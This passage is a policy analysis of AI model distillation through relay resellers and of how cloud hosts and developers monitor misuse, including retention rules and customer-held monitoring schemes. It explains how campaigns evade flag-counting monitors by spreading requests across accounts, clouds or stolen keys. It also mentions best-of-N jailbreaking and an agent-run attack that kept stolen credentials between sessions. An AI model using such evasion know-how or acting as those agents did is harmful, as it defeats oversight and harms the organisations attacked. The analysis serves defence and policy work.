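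Of those 10,867 relays, 10,809 ran one of two related open-source programs. This suggests that the scan looked for known software and would have missed relays running anything else. The rise to 80,000 could reflect more searching as well as more relays. A count of servers also doesn't measure how many people use them or how many accounts they hold.

Team Cymru also looked at traffic through a cluster of 304 relays hosted in the US. In eight days, more than 4,000 addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes of data to the relays and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen relays sent data straight to Anthropic. They uploaded 58 times as much as they downloaded, which could be a sign of large-scale automated querying. However, Team Cymru couldn't read the prompts or answers, so it couldn't tell whether the relays were being used for distillation. Programming assistants can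 produce a similar imbalance because they may send large amounts of code to get back a short correction.

### Signals of unauthorised use

Developers and hosts look for patterns across requests and accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is harmless, but when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all targeting the same narrow skill, someone is probably collecting training data.

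Each signal also has innocent explanations, so a developer needs several of them to agree.

| Signal | What looks suspicious | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Use day and night without a pause, or a new subscription that reaches its limit immediately | An automated agent, or a company moving an existing product to a new model |
| Repetition | Many versions of one prompt, aimed at one skill | A business processing thousands of similar documents |
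| Coordinated accounts | Accounts that become active together and send similar requests | Colleagues using the same software |
| Payment patterns | Apparently unrelated accounts that share a payment method | A company card, or an agency that pays for its clients |
| Network addresses | An address that doesn't fit the registered country or that belongs to a relay | A traveller, or staff using a company's private network |

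Relays weaken some of these signals more than others. According to CNAS, purchased accounts hide the customer's identity, and servers in other countries hide where a request comes from. The prompt still has to reach the model, so whoever runs the model can read it. On Bedrock, AWS runs Claude and can read the prompts, but Anthropic would be more likely to recognise an attempt to copy its model.

Mixing ordinary and harmful traffic makes it much harder to judge an account by its behaviour. Suppose a relay has 20,000 accounts that each handle 500 requests a day, and one of its customers wants a million answers in a month to train a model. If the relay spreads this work evenly, each account carries 50 of the customer's requests, out of about 15,000 that month. Someone reviewing a single account would see fewer than two suspicious requests a day, among ordinary requests for help with homework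 or debugging.

The developer then has no good option for that account. Closing it would cut off people who did nothing wrong beyond using a relay, and the customer's remaining requests would move to the other 19,999 accounts, while leaving it open would let the collection continue. The developer would face the same problem with someone planning a cyberattack whose questions arrive through thirty accounts, none of them registered to the attacker.

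Searching for similar prompts across all accounts works better because it can pick out a million related requests and ignore unrelated ones, such as homework questions. But it requires analysing every customer's conversations, including those of customers who have paid for privacy. With so many accounts compared, even a low error rate will affect many innocent people.

### Sharing indicators between companies

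A campaign can use OpenAI's own service, Azure and AWS at the same time, so each company sees only part of it. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. Team Cymru gave the affected providers the addresses of the relays it found. Addresses are easy to share because they don't reveal what anyone wrote, but they go out of date quickly when relays move.

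In September 2026 the US government endorsed wider sharing. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and of making distillation the core of their development strategy.

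The advisory supports Anthropic's claims and extends them to Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models. However, its findings are mostly assertions, and at least one date looks wrong. The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

The agencies recommend that companies look for abnormal accounts, prompts and networks, and compare activity across developers, cloud platforms and services like OpenRouter. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a summary of the advisory, lists signs including individual subscriptions with enterprise-level throughput and sudden changes in identifying details. The agencies also want stronger identity checks.

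The agencies also make a riskier suggestion, that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers or send the requests to a less capable model without saying so. This would make the collected data less valuable without alerting the collector. But a legitimate business that the developer wrongly suspects would receive worse answers with no way of knowing why. From the customer's point of view, this is model substitution by the developer itself. The practice is much easier to justify for confirmed distillers than for suspects. Suspects at least need some way to find out and object.

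Companies hesitate to share more information because they are unsure what US law allows. CNAS points to antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers and their messages. The Act lets a provider disclose information to protect its own rights or property, but it's unclear how far this exception covers routine sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share signals that don't include the text of messages. In 2014 the two agencies gave similar reassurance about sharing information on cyber threats.

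CNAS also suggests that companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts. If OpenAI and AWS both recorded the same hash, they could tell that they had received the same prompt without showing each other the text. Technology companies already share hashes of terrorist images and videos. Matching prompts is harder, because changing a single word completely changes an ordinary hash. The companies would need hashes that stay similar when the text does, and these would reveal somewhat more about what the customer wrote.

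The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, enables some information sharing among its members. When CNAS wrote in June 2026, xAI was not a member, and CNAS wanted the forum to admit services such as OpenRouter so that they could take part in this sharing. These services would have a reason to cooperate because their business depends on continued access to US models. Sharing non-textual signals wouldn't necessarily conflict with cloud companies' privacy promises. AWS's promise, for example, covers inputs and outputs, not an account's age or payment pattern.

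### Legal remedies

Feldman and colleagues argue that the US government already has the tools to act against the resellers. CNAS partly agrees. Opening accounts with fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, and using them may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Handling the proceeds could be money laundering.

In December 2024, Microsoft filed a civil lawsuit against the operators of a relay that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Azure. Customers used this access to make fake sexual images of people without their consent. Microsoft named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, and at least one of these legal systems was unlikely to help a US company. Relay operators can also start again under a new company name.

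CNAS proposes putting relay operators on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which US companies need a licence to export. CNAS acknowledges that a US company might still be free to answer a listed relay's requests, because the department has not treated access to a model over the internet as an export of a controlled item. The letter to Anthropic in June 2026 seems to have relied on a broader view of the department's powers, though only for a few weeks.

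To close the gap, CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency, which would allow a ban on selling AI services to named foreign organisations. Relay operators would face sanctions first, and Chinese AI developers would follow if they didn't stop. CNAS also asks Congress to pass two bills. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in April 2026, would create a public list of organisations that distil US models without permission. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

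Supporters of government action don't expect companies to solve the problem alone. A Just Security article argues that technical defences have failed to change the incentives of Chinese AI companies. But sanctions are slow and target specific named entities. The Atlantic Council compares them with controls on spyware, where sellers set up subsidiaries in other countries to get round restrictions at home. The Council recommends tracking the people behind a banned company as well as the company itself. The 304 relays that Team Cymru examined may be an easier target, because the companies hosting them are in the US, where courts can reach them.

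### Whether bans create the market

Qian makes the most serious case against access bans and identity checks, arguing that each new barrier has created a business that gets round it and that the latest of these businesses do harm. Account suppliers can pass identity checks by recruiting people in poorer countries to lend their documents and faces. Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove that they are human, is a precedent, because merchants in Cambodia and Kenya sold scans for less than $30. Ordinary programmers also send their work through relays, which are servers run by strangers, and AI developers can no longer trace anyone who uses one, including people with no connection to China.

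Price accounts for part of the demand, however. Willison notes that buyers want cheap tokens as well as a way past regional limits, so a relay that charged a seventh of the official price would keep many of its customers even if Anthropic opened sales in China. Lifting the ban would still help with detection, because people who would rather pay full price than trust a relay could become known customers, leaving fewer of them in relay traffic for others to hide among.

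Anthropic argues that distillation threatens security because copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and because foreign companies can pass the copied abilities to armies and intelligence services. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a related point about lost safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system based on DeepSeek's model.

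In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) objects that Washington calls it fair use when US companies train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on US models' output. This is a fair criticism of describing distillation as theft, but the security case against distillation would apply even if it were legal.

Bans may not slow anyone down, which would weaken the security case for them. Alibaba's alleged 29 million exchanges came to light after Anthropic had tightened its checks, and relay prices remain far below the official ones. One relay lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses. Identity checks do provide some useful evidence, as shared payment methods helped Anthropic see that DeepSeek's accounts were working together. But a developer can get such evidence without banning a whole country. In mid-2026, OpenAI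 was able to suspend API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation because it knew who they were.

Strict checks are most justified for models that could help a single user cause serious harm, such as those with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can restrict these models to a small number of customers, vet each one thoroughly and prohibit them all from reselling access. It can't do this for a cheap general model with millions of users, where a ban mostly moves students and programmers onto the relays that distillers use to hide their activity.

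## Monitoring by the cloud company that hosts the model

A customer that passes every check can still misuse a model. When a cloud company runs the model, it is usually responsible for detecting misuse. Before June 2026, AWS did this on Bedrock without storing any prompts or answers. Anthropic then required 30 days of storage to use its most capable models, and customers wanted to know who would hold the text and who could read it.

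### From the first scan to a query

The classifiers' scores let a host block a request immediately. Microsoft, for example, filters harmful content on Azure in real time.

The host then deletes the text or stores it. For some models it stores only the requests that a classifier flagged, and for others it stores everything. If someone later discovers a new kind of attack, a host that kept only flagged text can't search past requests for ones its classifier missed.

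AWS runs slower automated checks on the stored text, and for some models its staff may read what those checks or the classifiers flag. Microsoft first uses language models to review a sample of a suspicious customer's prompts and answers without storing them, and stores text only for human reviewers. These reviewers are employees who work from secured computers, need a manager's approval for temporary access and retrieve requests one at a time by ID. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

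If the host still suspects misuse, it asks the customer about it. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* tells customers to acknowledge an abuse report within 24 hours, investigate, and report what they found and fixed. A customer that believes it broke no rule should explain why, with example prompts where possible. AWS supplies a small sample of prompt IDs, but Bedrock's logging is off by default, so a customer that never turned it on may be unable to look up those prompts.

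In the lawyer's case, AWS would write to the reseller, which holds the account. The reseller would then need the application's maker to identify the user. AWS may suspend a customer that doesn't reply, so if the reseller misses one email, every business that buys through it could lose access.

### What each cloud company keeps

The rules depend on the model as well as the cloud company. The table shows the usual rules for the main groups of models in late 2026.

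| Cloud service and models | Text kept | Who may read it | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All, for up to 30 days | AWS staff | No text |
| Bedrock: OpenAI's models, except its open-weight ones | Flagged text, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | No text |
| Bedrock: older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 | None | Nobody | No text |
| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | Flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Google staff | Google is the developer |
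| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All, for up to 30 days | Google staff | Unclear for Claude; no stated sharing of text with OpenAI |
| Microsoft Foundry: OpenAI's models and others that Microsoft sells directly | A sample of suspicious text, for up to 30 days | Microsoft staff | No text |
| Microsoft Foundry: Claude | All text for Fable and Mythos, for 30 days; flagged text from any Claude model, for up to two years | Anthropic staff | Text, because Anthropic runs the service |

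AWS describes the Bedrock rules in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Bedrock rejects requests to Fable unless the customer has turned on a setting that lets AWS review the customer's text. The setting doesn't cause AWS to store text from models that don't require storage, and a company can block the setting across all its accounts. AWS is less clear about how much its staff may read. Its abuse-detection rules limit human review to flagged traffic, but elsewhere AWS says it may review any Fable request. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the storage requirement to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

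For most of its own models, Google may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers that have signed a Master Agreement, instead of accepting Google's online terms, are exempt by default. Because the exemption depends on the type of contract rather than the risk, someone using a password stolen from an exempt company would also escape this logging.

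A second group currently contains only a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may log all the model's prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. Google also turns them into anonymised *shingles*, short overlapping fragments for comparing texts. Master Agreement customers are again exempt from human review, but not from logging.

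The strictest group, "Advanced AI", covers the most capable models from other developers. It also covers some Claude models that are normally outside the group, when a customer uses them under Anthropic's programme for verified cybersecurity work. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* lets Google store text outside the customer's account, combine it with other data for safety purposes and have staff read it where necessary. If a reseller supplies these models to a business that hasn't accepted Google's own terms, the reseller's contract with that business must impose equivalent duties and let Google enforce them directly, a right that many developers lack against final customers.

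It is unclear what Anthropic receives from Google Cloud. Google says customers must allow it to share text from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with Anthropic, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the stored text stays in the cloud provider's environment. Google's statement could be outdated wording from the June launch, although Google has edited the surrounding text since then. In August, Google Cloud named only itself as running automated tools on the logs, but it now also names "Model Providers". Both companies could be right if Anthropic's tools run inside Google's cloud, though neither company says so.

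OpenAI can influence monitoring on Google Cloud without seeing customers' prompts or the models' answers. For OpenAI's top models, Google stores both in the United States by default. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that customers who want zero data retention have to ask Google, which passes the request to OpenAI for approval. Approval for OpenAI's own API doesn't apply to Google Cloud.

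On Microsoft Foundry, the two developers' models work very differently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models and stores text for up to 30 days, according to Microsoft employee Singh (2025) in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. Approved customers can opt out of storage and human review, and can check in their settings that storage is off. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. If automated review still finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on or face limits on access.

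Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft Foundry and offers Fable and Mythos there only on its own infrastructure. A customer that buys Fable from Microsoft therefore sends its text to Anthropic. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them.

### Why developers want stored records

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* justifies storing records with the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. It also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns.

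Comparing requests can help because a single flagged request may be only weak evidence of a disguised campaign. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests and 2% of requests from a campaign. A flag then only doubles the odds that a request belongs to the campaign. Since campaigns are rare, a single flagged request almost certainly comes from ordinary traffic.

In 2,000 requests, an ordinary customer would trigger about 20 flags and the campaign about 40. The ordinary customer's count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.45. The difference of 20 is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The table repeats the calculation for smaller numbers of requests.

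| Requests examined together | Expected flags, ordinary use | Expected flags, campaign | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 100, if the campaign uses 20 unlinked accounts | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 667, if it uses three clouds equally | 6.7 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000, if the host sees half of it | 10 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 4.5 |

Suppose the host investigates any account with at least 35 flags in 2,000 requests. It would catch about four in five such campaigns and wrongly investigate about 140 of every 100,000 ordinary accounts. If the attacker spread the requests over 20 accounts, the host might investigate any account with at least four flags in 100 requests. It would catch only one in seven of the attacker's accounts and wrongly investigate almost 2,000 of every 100,000 ordinary ones. If the host could link the 20 accounts, such as by a shared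 payment card, it could count flags across all 2,000 requests and distinguish the attacker from ordinary users as well as before.

In real traffic, a security company's legitimate work might trigger the flag far more than 1% of the time, so the company could look more suspicious than the campaign. A high count is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove misuse.

The calculation also doesn't show that anyone needs to store the text. A host could keep a running count of flags for each account and delete every prompt immediately. Before June 2026, AWS did something similar, using classifier scores to look for recurring behaviour.

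If the host stores the text of requests rather than only counts, it can run a better classifier over the past month's requests when a developer learns of a new attack. It can also find accounts that send nearly identical prompts, although storing fragments like Google's shingles may be enough for that. A person deciding whether 40 flags came from an attacker or a security company will also usually need to read some of the requests. These are good reasons to keep some text for a while, but the case for storing what a classifier has flagged is stronger than the case for storing everything from every customer.

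### Anthropic's 30-day rule

As late as early June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised that nobody would read customers' prompts or the models' answers.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology, and is available to the public, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic required conversations with both to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered them, and said the same rule would apply to future models with similar capabilities. It calls the models under this rule *Covered Models*. The rule mainly affected businesses that had arranged for zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans.

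AWS offered the two models on Bedrock only to customers that agreed to have their prompts and answers stored and shared with Anthropic. As Securosis pointed out, AWS warned in its launch announcement that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic had said the opposite in its explanation of the rule, apparently written before the launch, where it stated that text stored through Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Many customers cared most about whether their data would stay within AWS. Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models until July because of the US restrictions on foreign access.

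AWS later dropped the sharing requirement and took over the review itself. On 2 September it removed from its service terms a reference to the agreement covering data transfers to Anthropic (ConductAtlas, 2026), so it had probably made the switch by then. AWS doesn't share text even from customers that leave the old setting on. It still stores all Fable traffic and may have staff read it, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access.

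Anthropic lost direct access to the text, so it can no longer compare Bedrock requests with those on its own service. If an attacker spreads 2,000 requests evenly over Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's API, AWS sees a third of them, and the difference in the example falls from 4.5 standard deviations to 2.6. Anthropic also has to rely on AWS's reviewers to recognise new ways of getting round Claude's safeguards, which Anthropic's own staff would probably know better.

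It's also unclear whether AWS would tell Anthropic what it finds. AWS's current rules no longer mention sharing classifier scores with developers, though they don't rule it out. Anthropic may have negotiated access to AWS's findings in a private contract.

In return, Anthropic can sell Fable to Bedrock customers that refused to share their data, and it no longer has to protect their text or answer legal demands for it. It also kept most of what it wanted from the rule, because unlike in early June, the text is now kept for up to 30 days and someone can read it if a classifier raises an alarm. For a campaign that stays on Bedrock, AWS can do nearly everything Anthropic could have done, if it looks carefully and acts on what it finds.

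### Customers' objections

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* describes how the June rule would have affected businesses that had chosen Bedrock for its privacy. A regulated company would have had to amend its data-processing agreements, add Anthropic to its list of companies that handle personal data and reconsider its legal basis for each use. A healthcare customer asked whether it would need a separate agreement with Anthropic before sending patient data, since its existing agreement was with AWS. One German practitioner called the requirement a deal breaker.

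AWS made the problem worse by releasing the data-sharing setting at the same time as the models, without warning customers' security teams. Customers could block the setting across a whole organisation, but AWS mentioned this only deep in the documentation. Changes to the setting also appeared in a different log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing security alerts could miss them. Google, by contrast, promises 30 days' notice before it moves a generally available feature into its strictest group.

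Europeans also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from US companies, even data stored abroad. The law is a weak reason to prefer AWS over Anthropic, because both are US companies. It's a better reason not to store text at all, since neither company can hand over text it has deleted.

Anthropic isn't part of the process on Bedrock, but that didn't help customers on Foundry. When Anthropic and Microsoft made Claude generally available there in mid-2026, customers could restrict processing to the United States but not to the EU. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that, according to a practitioner working with a large Dutch bank, the bank didn't allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. Others found it easier to get approval for OpenAI's models because Microsoft runs them itself. These complaints come from LinkedIn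 and Reddit, so it's unclear how many customers shared them.

Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the storage rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. Its lawyers were examining whether the rule met Microsoft's data-protection standards, and employees could still use Claude models that didn't require storage. Microsoft was selling access to Claude at the time, so it is unlikely to have objected to Anthropic as a supplier.

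### Anthropic's reply and the choice of 30 days

Anthropic answered that it would delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases and use it only for safety, never to train models, Free Press Journal reported. Its June policy let a small group of approved reviewers read conversations that its systems had flagged for "potential serious harm" or that a customer had asked it in writing to examine. The reviewers' software stopped them from copying or downloading the text, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they opened it.

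These protections are substantial, but they apply only where Anthropic holds the data, so a Bedrock customer has to seek equivalent promises from AWS. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a later version of the policy, also loosens some of the wording. It drops the word "serious" and mentions "potential harm" only as an example of when staff may read a conversation. It also no longer mentions the block on copying. Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do, but a customer's lawyer would have less to rely on.

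Anthropic now accepts that some organisations find it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data because of privacy or regulatory obligations. It is introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring records themselves. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable for their own internal applications without having their data stored. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

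The exemption weakens any claim that Fable is too dangerous to offer without stored records. Anthropic evidently considers the risk acceptable for some customers, at least for a few months. But it can choose those customers, and a disguised campaign is less likely to run through an established company's internal application than through an account opened last week. This suggests that the decision to store records could depend on the customer as well as the model.

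No public evidence shows that 30 days is the right period. In the example, a campaign that sends 2,000 requests over 60 days leaves about 1,000 in a 30-day record, and the difference falls to 3.2 standard deviations. Doubling the storage period to 60 days would bring it back to 4.5, and longer periods would help with slower campaigns. Because the calculation always favours keeping more data, a company can't use it to decide how long is enough.

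Other companies' storage periods don't show how long records should be kept either. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* gave a period of 30 days for flagged prompts to Google's own models, and Google has since raised that to 90. To justify a period, a developer would need to publish how long the campaigns it detected had lasted, and how many it would have missed with a week of records or caught with three months. Anthropic could probably produce such figures from its own service, where it began investigating campaigns before the 30-day rule existed.

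## Monitoring when the customer keeps the records

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) lets customers keep their own monitoring records. Anthropic announced it on 1 September 2026 and opened an early version to eligible customers on 23 November. OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. In both systems, the developer's software searches the records for misuse, but the developer's staff can't read them, so the customer has to investigate whatever the software finds.

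### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Suppose a bank uses Claude Fable under EFS. Real-time classifiers still check each request and can block it. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, after Claude answers, the service moves the text to storage in the bank's own cloud account and promptly deletes its temporary copy. The bank decides who can open the storage, encrypts the records with keys it controls, and logs access.

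However, Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that these records, which can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and answer, are in a protected format that the customer's own team can't read directly. Anthropic calls them "Sealed Safety Data". The seal may be meant to keep competitors from using the reasoning for distillation. It should also make it harder for a customer to edit a record undetected.

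Software then searches a rolling window of the records for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen passwords or keys, and for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out in September that Anthropic hadn't said how long the window was, which made it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out. Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, says customers must keep the records for 30 days, so the window is probably no longer than that. Metz also mentions "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that scans happen every 15 minutes.

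The company that runs the model generally runs the scan too. AWS runs the safeguards on Bedrock, Google runs them on the version of Claude it operates, and the data stays in their respective environments, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a *Safety Case*. This file lists the type of harm, the case's status and the ID numbers of the conversations, but contains no prompts or answers. The bank can send it straight to the software its security team already uses for other alerts. The team reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic. According to Abdullahi, the team has seven days to do this on Anthropic's own service. Since the stored records are sealed, the team needs either a way to open the flagged ones or its own logs of the same conversations.

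EFS covers ordinary requests through Anthropic's main API but not uploaded files or data from running code, and EFS customers can't submit bulk jobs or use Anthropic's hosted agents. A hospital can't use EFS in a workspace set up for HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, even though healthcare providers were among those who objected to compulsory storage. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features that EFS doesn't cover. If the bank uploads a file through one of those features, Anthropic stores it under the feature's normal rules, and the bank may wrongly assume that it holds the only copy.

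According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies of text once it has reached the customer's storage. Anthropic's documentation could undermine that promise, because it lists the company's right to keep flagged text for up to two years under a heading about retention "regardless of arrangement". This exception may apply only to the older form of zero data retention. A bank should get written confirmation of whether the exception covers its data before sending anything confidential.

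### Whether Anthropic also receives the alert

Anthropic said in September that flags "go directly to the customer" and didn't mention receiving any itself. But Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also gets an alert, but not access to the related data. Abdullahi likewise reports that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata.

These accounts are compatible. The customer gets the information it needs to find the conversations, while Anthropic learns that the software has raised an alert. The September announcement was mainly about who would review the text and left out what Anthropic would learn. Anthropic's knowledge of the alert matters for oversight because it means the customer can't quietly ignore it.

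It's less clear what Anthropic receives from Bedrock or from the version of Claude that Google runs. If all the data stays with the cloud company, as Help Net Security reports, Anthropic may learn of an alert only when AWS or Google passes it on.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already runs automated checks on each request from customers with zero data retention. PSP adds a search across related requests, so it needs access to earlier prompts and answers. OpenAI says customers with zero data retention keep this text on infrastructure they control. It is also developing an option in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

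When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only a safety signal, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and choose to show OpenAI some of the text, for example to explain legitimate work.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a storage period or say where the scanning software runs. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September but may not have published it. Anthropic has released documentation for customers setting up EFS, but its earlier technical paper was about its June storage rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch.

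| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | The customer's account on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage | The customer's infrastructure; encrypted storage at OpenAI is in development |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| Where the scanning software runs | With AWS or Google for models they run; otherwise apparently with Anthropic | OpenAI's announcement doesn't say |
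| What the developer learns | That there is an alert, with metadata but no text | The type and severity of the suspected misuse |
| Who investigates | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic | The customer, which may share text with OpenAI |
| Who is eligible | Business customers that Anthropic approves | Eligible business and API customers, but not consumer ChatGPT plans |
| What is in use | A public beta, with Microsoft Foundry to follow | Tests with early customers in August; OpenAI planned a wider rollout from September |

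EFS is further along. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested it privately before the beta, although its features may still change. On Bedrock, eligible customers' temporary exemption from storage ends on 31 December. AWS says it will then keep all their traffic for up to 30 days, and in October it still described customer-owned storage and keys as plans. A Bedrock customer that wants to keep its own records therefore has only a few weeks to set up EFS.

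The best evidence that PSP has progressed comes from Snowflake, a data company that worked with OpenAI on the design. In October, Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* explained how the company's own misuse detector could take in OpenAI's signals, but reported no results from doing so.

In these systems, "zero data retention" now means only that the developer won't hold a readable copy of the text, and someone still has to keep it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observes that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something.

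### A stolen key

Suppose a thief steals the key that connects a bank's software to the model and uses it for three weeks to plan a break-in at another company. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave Axios an example of how this might look. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either question on its own could come from an engineer at the bank.

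The bank's own traffic would also hide the thief's. Suppose the bank sends 2,000 requests a day through this key, or 42,000 in three weeks, and the thief adds 2,000 over the same period. At the flag rates from the earlier example (1% for ordinary requests and 2% for the attack), the classifier would raise about 460 flags. If all 44,000 requests were ordinary, it would raise about 440, with a standard deviation of about 21. The thief's extra 20 flags would be within normal variation, although the same 2,000 requests would stand out clearly on an account of their own.

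Counting flags alone, which a host can do without storing any text, would therefore miss this thief. The software would have to distinguish the thief's requests from the bank's by their content or by details such as an unfamiliar network address. Both EFS and PSP could do this in principle because their software can read the text.

Under EFS, suppose the software connects the thief's requests on day 12. The bank's security team receives the Safety Case, finds that no employee was doing this work and cancels the key. The team can do this faster and more reliably than Anthropic could, because it knows who works at the bank and what they should be doing. But if the team takes the full seven days to investigate the alert, the thief can continue until day 19 of a 21-day attack.

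A seven-day wait is even more of a problem when AI agents carry out the attack, because they can work around the clock and might finish before anyone at the bank opened the file. In September, Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic could suspend the key as soon as it got its own alert, but without the text it couldn't easily tell the thief from the bank's own security testers.

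Under PSP, OpenAI would learn the type and severity of the misuse and could act without waiting for the bank. It could stop the thief on day 12 if it judged the signal serious enough. But it would also risk cutting off legitimate software that used the same key. At a bank, that might interrupt customer service over what turned out to be an authorised security test.

Both systems would have more trouble if the thief had stolen keys from twenty companies. If the software searches one customer's records at a time, it would find only a twentieth of the attack in each set and might raise no alerts. Even if several alerts appeared, their type and severity wouldn't show that the prompts matched. To connect the alerts, the software would have to compare text or fingerprints of text across customers, which many customers would probably resist.

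### When the customer is the attacker

Suppose instead that the key belongs to a small security firm whose director knows that a client has paid it to break into a competitor's network. The prompts could be the same as the thief's, so the real-time classifiers might block some of them and the scan might still find the pattern. But the people who investigate the alert work for the firm carrying out the attack.

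Under EFS, the firm would probably report that it was testing a client's security with permission. Anthropic couldn't read the conversations to check this, but it could notice if the firm kept triggering the same kind of alert, answered late or always gave the same explanation. It could also ask for evidence, such as a contract with the client, and contact the client. If it wasn't satisfied with the answers, Anthropic could stop serving the firm.

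PSP may work slightly better here because OpenAI explicitly plans to use the signal to decide on enforcement. If OpenAI cut off the firm's access, the firm would have to persuade OpenAI to restore it. But the firm could choose which conversations to share and leave out those that named the target, so OpenAI would still be judging the case on evidence the firm had selected.

Snowflake's trial suggests that acting on the signal alone would also hurt honest security firms. Its detector first screens the steps an AI agent has taken, then reassesses suspicious cases using information such as the user's job and permissions. Over three weeks, Snowflake tested it on about 6,000 sessions from staff who attack systems to find weaknesses. The first stage found potentially risky activity by every staff member. Once the detector took account of the tests they had permission to run, it issued no alerts.

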